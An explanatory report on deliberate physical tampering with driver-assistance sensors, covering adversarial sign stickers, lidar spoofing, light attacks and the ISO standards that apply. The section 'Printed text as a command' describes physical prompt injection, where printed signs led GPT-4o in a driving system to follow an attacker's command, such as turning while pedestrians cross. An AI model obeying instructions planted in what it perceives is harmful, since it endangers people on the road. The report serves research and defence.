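# Deliberate Physical Tampering with Driver-Assistance Systems: Safety Standards, Defences and the Case for Requiring Resistance

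## How driver assistance sees the road, and what counts as tampering

A driver-assistance system steers, brakes, accelerates or gives warnings while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. Examples include adaptive cruise control, lane centring and automatic emergency braking. These systems depend on cameras, and often on radar, ultrasonic sensors or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Software, much of it built from neural networks, turns the sensor data into a description of nearby lanes, signs and other road users, a stage engineers call perception.

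Anyone who can change what reaches the sensors may therefore be able to change what the car does, without access to its computers. Tampering means doing so deliberately, by physical means: altering a sign, putting stickers on the road, shining light at a camera, covering a sensor, or fitting something to the vehicle. Since 2017 researchers have shown that some of these methods work, first on models they had built and later on production cars.

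### Who is watching the road

How much a deception matters depends partly on whether a person is watching when it happens. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know by its number, J3016, defines the levels by the role that the human and the system each have in driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, condenses the scheme into a chart along these lines:

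| Level and SAE name | What the feature does | Who watches the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Driver | Blind-spot warning, emergency braking |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Supports steering or speed | Driver | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Supports steering and speed together | Driver | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
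| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | System, but the human must take over on request | Traffic-jam chauffeur |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | System | Local driverless taxi |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | System | None on the road at the start of 2026 |

A level describes the feature in use rather than the car, so one vehicle can run at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. SAE excludes warnings and emergency braking from driving automation because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role, though the popular chart lists them under Level 0. Under either classification, they are driver assistance. Features at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, and the person in the driver's seat is not driving while one is engaged.

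Liability also shifts to the manufacturer at Level 3 and above, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), which gives this as one reason why BMW and Mercedes-Benz are retreating from Level 3 while building more capable Level 2 systems. Mercedes planned to open early access to a point-to-point assistance system in some Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Under new UN rules, Level 2 systems may now start some manoeuvres themselves, such as a lane change, with the driver still responsible for the result, the Hungarian motoring site Vezess reported in *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026). Road-safety researchers warned in the same article that drivers pay less attention as the system does more, and that nobody can reliably take over in an instant after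 a long spell of passive supervision. Drivers are therefore still the safeguard if a Level 2 system is deceived, even though they have less and less to do while it is working.

### From a roadside sign to a change of speed

A car with a camera behind the windscreen can use it to read a 35 mph sign. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues from two EU bodies, describes the car's software as a pipeline that runs from perception through planning to control.

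Driver assistance starts with the camera, which is hard to replace for reading signs. Radar and lidar measure where objects are but do not register colour, so they are little help in telling a 35 from an 85. The raw image usually needs some preparation. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examined the software of a Tesla, in which a program first compressed the image's range of brightness to suit the neural network.

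Then the software has to find the sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, distinguish a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, from a detector, which selects boxes within a wide scene and labels each one. A road camera needs a detector because a sign fills very little of its picture. Detectors place their boxes imprecisely. They also tend to miss small objects, because the networks in common use shrink the image as they process it. Dede and colleagues note that signs can be lost in this process.

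As the car approaches, the camera takes many pictures of the same sign, and tracking software links the detections from frame to frame. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, expected a vehicle to classify frames only at intervals and take a majority vote. Voting removes a stray error caused by a passing reflection, but it does much less against a sticker because the sticker is there in every frame.

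The system may then combine the reading with other data. Radar can give a position for a car ahead that differs from the camera's. The most likely check on the number on a sign is a map with stored speed limits, if the car has one and it is up to date.

After reading a speed limit sign, some cars only show the limit to the driver. Others, such as the 2016 Teslas, offer it to the cruise control. Stumpf (2020) pointed out in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the sign was one of several inputs to the Teslas' cruise control, and that the main one was whether there was a vehicle in front. A false limit could make the car speed up on an open road, but not drive into stopped traffic.

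### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The textbook version starts from a correctly handled image and looks for a small change that does the most damage. In the notation of surveys such as Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, slightly simplified, the attacker solves:

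maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, f the model and δ the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The condition on the right keeps the size of the change below a limit ε, so that a person notices little or nothing. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign.

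That formula assumes control over every pixel. Someone standing at the roadside controls only the surface of one object, and the object must go on deceiving the model while the car moves. Eykholt and colleagues listed what gets in the way. Distance and angle change continuously, and so does the light. The background differs from one view to the next. A change too faint for human eyes may also be too faint for the camera, and printers do not reproduce colours exactly. Their method therefore swaps the small change for a localised one and optimises over many views at once. Leaving out its penalties for size and for unprintable colours, and stated for the untargeted case, it comes to:

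maximise the average of L( f(x + T(M·δ)), y ) over many views x

M is a mask, equal to one where the sticker may go and zero elsewhere, and T warps the sticker to match each view of the sign. Because the average covers photographs from different distances and angles, a pattern that works from only one spot scores badly. The resulting sticker is plainly visible and relies on looking like graffiti to avoid suspicion.

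Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they can only feed in images and observe the output, which may be just a label or may include a confidence score. In a transfer attack, they design the pattern on a model they can inspect and then try it on the closed one, hoping that both rely on similar features. Carmakers do not publish their perception models, so an outsider would normally depend on transfer or on patient trial and error with a real car.

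### The early demonstrations

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a smartphone mounted on a car, which drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They tested the images on two sign classifiers that they had built and whose workings they fully knew. One classified the sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand and did not test any car's own perception system.

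Lu and colleagues thought the cropping was decisive. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as genuine ones. They argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, as well as the variation in where a real detector places its boxes. The objection was fair, and it limited what anyone could conclude about cars. But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method deceived YOLO too, so the objection no longer offered general reassurance.

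In 2019 Tencent Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a production car, a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The team tried to make a lane line disappear and managed it only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. It concluded that the lane recognition was robust in that respect, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. Creating a false lane was easier. The car detected a few small stickers on the road surface at an intersection as a lane and, with its steering assistance on, followed them towards the oncoming side. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to study the software, but the stickers work without that access. In a statement that the lab published with its results, Tesla said this was "not a real-world concern" because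 a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to.

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer-security company McAfee, describes the case that most people remember. The 18-month project began with stickers designed using a webcam and the team's own classifier. The stickers also worked almost at once on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose camera system used the EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye (Tesla's "hardware pack 1"). The researchers then removed stickers one by one to find when the effect would stop, but even with a single short strip of black tape on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, the car's display showed 85.

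The misread limit changed the car's speed only if the driver engaged cruise control. On the first version of Tesla's system, a double tap on the lever engaged it and set the displayed limit as the target speed, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. Stumpf says the test driver braked at 50 mph, well short of the 50 mph increase described in press reports. In what the team called very limited testing, McAfee could not deceive Mobileye's newest camera in a 2020 vehicle. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the affected hardware. Other makes used the same chip, but nobody appeared to have tested them.

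In MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, a Mobileye spokesperson did not regard tricking the camera as an attack and suggested that the altered sign would fool a human too. The spokesperson also said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone but would also use sources such as crowdsourced maps. McAfee's answer to the point about human readers, that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it, is anecdotal. The final version of the tape was not produced by optimisation, as a textbook adversarial input would be. It is still an adversarial input because people chose it to produce a wrong reading, and copying it takes far less skill than copying a computed pattern.

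These three demonstrations all used older hardware or home-made models, so they cannot show how cars now on sale respond to such things.

### Sorting tampering from its neighbours

The taped sign, the stop-sign stickers and the false lane are all examples of tampering with the scene. The person responsible never touches the car, and every passing vehicle with a similar weakness is exposed.

Tampering can also target the sensor. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a pattern of dots on the camera itself, so nobody has to alter each object, and a person inspecting the objects finds nothing wrong. Shining light into a camera or covering it is also sensor tampering, though it exploits no particular flaw in the model. Sensor tampering usually affects one vehicle, and a sticker or a cover requires access to it.

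The remaining target is the vehicle or its driver monitoring, the equipment that checks whether the driver is paying attention to the road. A device that makes the car detect hands on the wheel when there are none doesn't change how the car perceives the road, but it removes the human check on that perception. The person who fits the device is often the driver, which is unusual for an attack.

Attacks can also be grouped by their effect, regardless of target. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting something that is there, as when Tencent Keen Security Lab erased a lane line. An appearing attack makes it detect something that is not there, such as the false lane. The taped sign falls into neither group, because the system detects a real sign but misreads the number.

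Breaking into the software is different from physical tampering. Tencent Keen Security Lab also took over the Tesla's computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but this was ordinary hacking and did not change what the sensors picked up.

Ordinary failure is harder to distinguish from tampering. Dede and colleagues describe how sign recognition gets worse in direct sunlight, in heavy rain, and when an obstacle or sticker covers part of the sign. If a teenager puts a band's sticker on a speed-limit sign with no thought of cruise control, any misreading that follows is an ordinary failure, even if the camera receives the same image as it would from McAfee's altered sign. Random stickers mostly do nothing (McAfee's own classifier handled them well), but an attacker can keep trying stickers until one works and then put it where it does the most harm.

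Careless misuse involves no physical change. A driver who reads messages while adaptive cruise control is on has altered neither the road nor the car, and SAE states explicitly that this person is still the driver, even while neglecting that role. Someone who defeats the driver monitoring to read those messages is tampering. This probably also counts as feature abuse under ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that work as built but prove inadequate.

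## Establishing which manipulations work on real vehicles

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, provides the best evidence so far on how newer cars read altered signs. The researchers tested sticker designs that had worked on research models on four production cars. Most had no effect, but two made one car fail to recognise stop signs in every run.

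### Stickers on four production cars

The researchers tested four borrowed or rented cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they called the cars C1 to C4 and listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which one they had not tested. The tests used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. C1 could read only the stop sign, C3 and C4 only the speed limit sign, and C2 both, so there were five sign-reading functions to attack.

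Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, which do the most direct damage to a sign-detection system. Three published methods had already transferred between research models in physical tests: a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers that targets detectors, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. The team used all three as transfer attacks, designing the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. With five functions, this gave 30 combinations of function, method and detector.

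None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods from the papers, with advice from those teams. On research models, the rebuilt versions scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Errors in the rebuilding are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the cars.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three runs for each combination. Because a production car does not show what its software detects from frame to frame, they judged each attack by the dashboard display. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They checked for speed limits at the moment of passing because the three cars that read them updated their displays only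 then.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign function, and each worked in all three runs. The same car still read speed limits correctly regardless of the stickers. Jia and colleagues' method had the best published transfer rate and had previously deceived a production car of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars in this test. In this small sample, the published rates did not predict which attack would work on a car.

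The 51.6% and 6.67% figures measure different things. The original papers mostly counted how often a research model went wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues counted combinations in which a car failed to display a sign in time. An attack can often fool a research model without ever stopping a car from displaying the sign in time.

Three runs per combination is not many, though the earlier tests on production cars had only one. The team estimated that its results represent at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including the brand the team left out, and assumes that one model is typical of its whole brand.

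Nobody outside the manufacturer knows why C2's stop-sign function was so weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that new models take a long time to get from the laboratory into cars. They reported the results to the manufacturers of all four cars.

### What a car does after it detects a sign

Wang and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to a design feature they call spatial memorization. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

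They found this by showing a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removing the sign, waiting for up to a minute, and then driving past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit as they passed, and with a stop sign, C2 kept the display on until it had passed the spot. All three cars did this in every trial, but C1 never did.

This feature makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect a sign during its approach, and that an attack deceives it with probability p at each one. If the chances are independent:

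P(hiding attack succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing attack succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Because the car stores a sign after a single detection, a hiding attack has to work every time, while an appearing attack has to work only once. With n = 10, a hiding attack with p = 0.9 keeps the sign hidden for the whole approach only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An appearing attack with p = 0.1 puts a false sign into memory about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). To hide a sign in nine approaches out of ten, an attacker would need a p of about 0.99.

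Wang and colleagues let p vary with distance and multiply the values together. They consider two to five chances realistic, because the cars needed no more than a second to store a sign and a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds. With n = 5, an attack with p = 0.5 would hide a sign 3% of the time and make one appear 97% of the time.

An average success rate over the whole approach can conceal how much an attack's success varies with distance. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had an average success rate of 56.8% over the last 30 metres on the model they were made for. They worked almost perfectly from beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that remembers signs it has detected would have plenty of opportunity to detect this one. Wang and colleagues put the overall rate at 6.6% after allowing for memory. They also compared the hiding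 and appearing attacks from Zhao and colleagues' paper. The hiding attack did better frame by frame, but the appearing attack did better once memory was included. When the attacks transferred to other models, hiding then succeeded 12.4% of the time and appearing 64.2%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because successive views show the same sticker in the same light. A sticker that deceives the car at 20 metres is more likely to deceive it at 18. If every view gave the same result, both formulas would reduce to p and the asymmetry would disappear. Real approaches presumably fall between full independence and identical results, so pⁿ probably underestimates the chance of hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ probably overestimates the chance of faking one.

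Memory also doesn't explain the results on the cars very well. C1 resisted every attack without such memory, and the only car to fail, C2, had it. Wang and colleagues call it only one potential major factor. The cars' detectors may instead differ too much from the public ones the team used to design the stickers.

Speed also matters, and the rooftop test's low speed favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4. If the car needs a second to store a sign, the slow approach gives it about six times as many chances. By the same arithmetic, a hiding attack with p = 0.9 would succeed in about 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. Some of the 28 combinations that failed on the roof might therefore have worked at road speed, but no one has published a test of this.

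Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested appearing attacks on production cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign-recognition systems classify as traffic signs. They report a 97% success rate against the sign recognition in cars from two leading brands, across two types of sign and several positions. This is what the memory argument predicts, but it isn't a clean confirmation, because the method was new as well as the type of attack, and two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study. Still, the result means that the 6.67% figure should not reassure anyone about false signs. On a simulation-based test platform, the new attack caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while the older attacks caused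 none.

Neither formula covers a misread sign, such as McAfee's taped speed limit. If a car replaces its stored reading with each new one, only the last reading before it passes the sign matters. If it keeps the first reading, the outcome depends on how the sign looks from far away. Wang and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Projected light

Someone can also deceive a camera with light, which leaves nothing on the sign. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real. These images need only an ordinary video projector, but people can see them too, and they wash out in bright light.

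Near-infrared light avoids the first problem because it is invisible to people but detectable by many camera sensors. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected patterns onto real signs using equipment costing less than $50. On research models, they could make the software misread a sign as another sign they had chosen, with success rates of up to 100%, including in some tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h.

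The attack depends on a camera without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues argue that many modern cars have such cameras, since a filter costs money and makes the camera see less well in the dark. They also assume that the car relies on vision alone, and that the attacker can query the sign classifier and get its confidence scores. They told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi about the attack, but their success rates come from research models, not those companies' products.

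### Lidar

Lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates the distance to an object from the time their reflections take to return. The sensor has to distinguish its own echoes from other light, and an attacker with a laser can exploit this by adding false echoes, so that the sensor detects an object that isn't there, or by overwhelming the real echoes, so that it misses a real object. This takes specialised equipment and considerable skill, particularly because the beam has to stay on a small sensor while the car moves.

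Earlier teams had spoofed lidar only on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds and tracks the lidar on an approaching vehicle and aims at it automatically, which let them attack vehicles moving at driving speed from a distance. They also designed an object-removal attack that can work on newer lidars, which vary their pulses to identify their own echoes.

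Their removal test on a vehicle with driving software was much slower. A small test vehicle running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, moved at 5 km/h on a private road at night with a licensed driver in control. They kept the speed low to protect the facilities. The high-speed work shows that aiming at a moving car is less of an obstacle than it was, but not how a production car would respond.

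Spoofed lidar points do not necessarily make a driving system detect an obstacle. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers fed spoofed points into the perception software of Baidu Apollo, another open-source driving system, but none of the simple strategies produced an obstacle. A real vehicle seven metres ahead returns many more points over a much wider angle than the spoofing equipment could create, and the detector ignored the small cluster.

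*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review that follows sensor attacks through to their consequences, lists further conditions that a removal attack must meet to cause a collision. The system must give the lidar more weight than its other sensors, and the attack must continue with little interruption and take effect at close range. An attacker might get round the other sensors by deceiving them at the same time. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) describes a phantom object that appears to both camera and lidar, but only in a simulation.

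Some lidar attacks need no laser. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, deceived lidar object detection with passive materials at distances of 1 to 14 metres. Passive objects cost less than a tracking laser and do not have to be aimed at a moving car, so they may be the more practical threat. All of this applies only to vehicles with lidar. Sato and colleagues call lidar crucial to Level 4 automation, but many driver-assistance systems do not use it.

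### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one picture that shows both the bright and the dark parts of a scene. This common form of high dynamic range (HDR) imaging relies on the light staying the same during all the exposures. When a lamp pulses, some exposures receive much more of its light than others. The merged picture can then come out too dark or too bright, or lose contrast in places, before any recognition software receives it.

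In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight camera platforms, from a smartphone to a driver-assistance device, and the effects varied a lot. Compared with steady light of the same brightness, the pulses made half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera almost black, while other cameras produced brighter pictures. A camera without HDR, included for comparison, also darkened severely in more than a quarter of its frames, so part of the effect seems to come from strong flashing light in general.

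The driver-assistance device was a comma 3X, which runs the open-source software openpilot. The car was parked, and the lamp stood three metres in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian got brighter, with glare around them. Without the pulses, openpilot's screen showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way, but it showed neither when the lamp was pulsing. Domeke and colleagues do not attribute the missing path to any particular part of the software.

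Domeke and colleagues positioned the lamp where the attack was most likely to work. In their simulations, the effect weakened sharply beyond about ten metres, and in daylight the change in brightness stayed below about 8% even at the closest range. A car at 30 mph covers the last ten metres to a lamp in less than a second. The attack looks more relevant to a car in slow traffic at night than to one on a motorway, but they did not test a moving vehicle.

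### Stripes and stereo depth

A pair of cameras can measure distance in roughly the way two eyes do. The software looks for the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. This shift is the disparity, d. With cameras of focal length f mounted a distance B apart, the distance to the point is:

Z = f·B / d

Nearer objects have larger disparities. The method works as long as each point has only one good match. On a pattern that repeats every s pixels, a disparity of d fits about as well as d + s or d + 2s, and if the software picks the wrong one, it gets the wrong distance.

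*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a test in which a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A test vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in conventional matching software and in AI models, across several sensors. Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can have the same effect, so the failure can also happen without tampering.

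Repetition alone may not be enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a plain repeating pattern had little effect, and the software estimated a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. A small patch worked only after the researchers gave the pattern more structure. The Florida team also found that a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place, so design and position probably both matter.

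Researchers have tested other stereo attacks on real cameras or driving software, but not on the stereo system of a car on sale. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a small ground vehicle with industrial cameras, which drove towards printed patches from ten metres away to two. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) put a vehicle with a deceptive texture in front of one controlled by Baidu Apollo, to test whether the depth error would affect how Apollo drove.

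### Tape and scratches on the sensor

The cheapest equipment is a piece of tape. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports on "Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors", which researchers from Munich presented at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. Putting a particular kind of tape over a lidar or a camera makes the sensor give a misleading view of the scene. The attacker has to touch the car, but the sensors are on the outside and, as Laskov remarks, owners hardly ever check them.

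*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines damage to the camera's lens, which can distort estimates of depth. A scratch is harder to recognise as tampering than a sticker, since lenses also get scratched by accident. Unlike a roadside attack, tape and scratches travel with the car, so the attacker doesn't have to predict when it will pass or keep a beam on it.

### Printed text as a command

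A conventional sign reader picks from a fixed list of signs. It may pick the wrong one, but it cannot act on a sentence. Some research systems instead decide what a vehicle should do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Any writing in the camera's view then enters the model along with the developer's instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that printed text can work as a command to such a model. This is a physical form of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a language model is only supposed to process.

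Their driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images to get a driving action. The images came from a public collection of street scenes, and the researchers added the signs digitally. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 81.8% of the time the system gave the command the attacker wanted. The signs worked just as well on images the team had not used to design them. In one scene, the system correctly chose to brake for pedestrians at a crossing, but with the sign in view it chose to turn left while people were still crossing.

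Plain signs often failed. The sign's wording mattered most, followed by its appearance. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so people nearby may not understand the sign that the model acts on.

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them with a small robot car. A second robot blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly commanded the car to proceed in about 4% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as an indication that moving forward was safe. The percentages are based on commands GPT-4o gave for photographs from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and are not crash rates. The team's fullest test of a continuous journey used a drone in a flight simulator, where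 a sign diverted it to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs.

The experiments did not use a production car, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. The headline of The Decoder's article, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, therefore goes further than the experiments. The result has little direct bearing on most driver assistance on sale, because the attack needs a language model that influences what the vehicle does. A manufacturer that gives a language model this role adds a new weakness, which it cannot remove by making the camera better at reading. In these tests, GPT-4o was easier to command than InternVL, a smaller open model, and the researchers attributed this to GPT-4o's better ability to read text.

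### Judging the next result

New attacks appear every few months, usually with a high success rate in the summary. Whether that rate is good evidence about a real car depends on whether the researchers tested a model by itself or a whole system, on single frames or an entire drive, and with software from a laboratory or a production car. It also depends on whether the attack changed the vehicle's motion or only a display.

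*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports success rates of up to 90% for patches around the edge of a traffic sign. The researchers tested sign classifiers on photographs of printed samples, and the patches changed the labels the classifiers gave. That is a good reason to try the patches on a car, but the percentage doesn't measure how often a car would fail. The table covers the same questions for some of the other results.

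| Result | What the researchers tested | Movement | What changed | Production car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False lane, 2019 | Whole system | Driving | Steering | Yes |
| Taped speed limit, 2020 | Whole system | Driving | Display and speed | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Sign-recognition function | 5 mph | Display | Yes, four |
| Sato and colleagues, object removal | Open-source driving software | 5 km/h | Objects in the lidar data | No, small test vehicle |
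| Domeke and colleagues | Add-on driver-assistance device | Parked | Camera image and displayed path | No, add-on device |
| Burbano and colleagues, DriveLM | Vision-language model | Still images | Text command | No |
| Burbano and colleagues, robot car | Vision-language model | Photographs from the robot | Text command | No |

Only the two oldest results in the table show a production car changing its steering or speed. The newer work covers more kinds of attack and is usually more careful, but it either records only what the car's display shows or uses research equipment. This is partly because causing driving errors at speed is dangerous and obtaining several cars is expensive.

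The same questions apply to tests in which the manipulation fails. A car that is unaffected by a sticker at 5 mph on a sunny afternoon might be affected at 30 mph or at dusk, and a car that resists stickers may still be vulnerable to projected light.

An attack's success rate can include cases where the model would have given the same command anyway. When Burbano and colleagues ran DriveLM with InternVL on new images, the model gave the attacker's preferred command 51% of the time with the sign in the picture and 33% of the time without it. The sign therefore accounts for only 18 percentage points.

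## Deciding which standard covers a manipulated input

The international standards for road vehicles divide safety work by cause, so when a car misreads a sign, its maker has to work out why before anyone can judge how serious the problem is. A broken camera, a working camera that reads faded signs badly and a camera that someone has tried to deceive come under three different standards, each with its own way of rating the risk. Tampering is hard to place in this scheme because it involves an attacker, but the weakness the attacker exploits is often an ordinary limit of the perception software.

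### How the standards divide hazards by cause

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three standards, one jointly with SAE. The oldest, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. These malfunctions can result from random hardware failures or from systematic faults such as software bugs. Engineers rate the resulting hazards in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended, so it covers a loose connection that corrupts the camera's data but normally not a sound camera whose software misreads a 3 as an 8.

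ISO 21448 covers that second kind of failure. Its introduction explains that a system that relies on sensors can behave dangerously without any fault, because it perceives its surroundings wrongly or copes badly with variations in sensor input (ISO, 2022). ISO calls this shortcoming a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign, or a limit in the system's performance. The insufficiency does no harm until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake.

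The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver switches on a motorway feature in town and the car fails to react to a stop sign.

The third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Engineers rate the risks in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

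A table in ISO 21448 assigns attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. It assigns the effects of weather, other road users and passive infrastructure, which presumably includes road signs, to ISO 21448 itself, ISO 26262 and some more specialised standards.

ISO 21448 does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. In its forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), feature abuse meant an intentional alteration to the system's operation. Both descriptions fit a driver who installs a device to defeat the hands-on-wheel check, but not a stranger who puts tape on a road sign, because the stranger is not using the system and has not altered it. If ISO 21448 excludes the taped sign, it does so as a cybersecurity threat.

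### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 goes far into how a maker can show that a neural network is safe. To help with this, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard.) ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends the two older standards for the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in those parts.

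ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace the older standards. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) describes a process in which engineers first design the system under ISO 26262 and assign safety requirements to its elements, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to any element that uses AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of AI that estimates a battery's charge, uses only these two documents because the battery system has no complex sensors. A sign reader has a camera, so it also needs ISO 21448.

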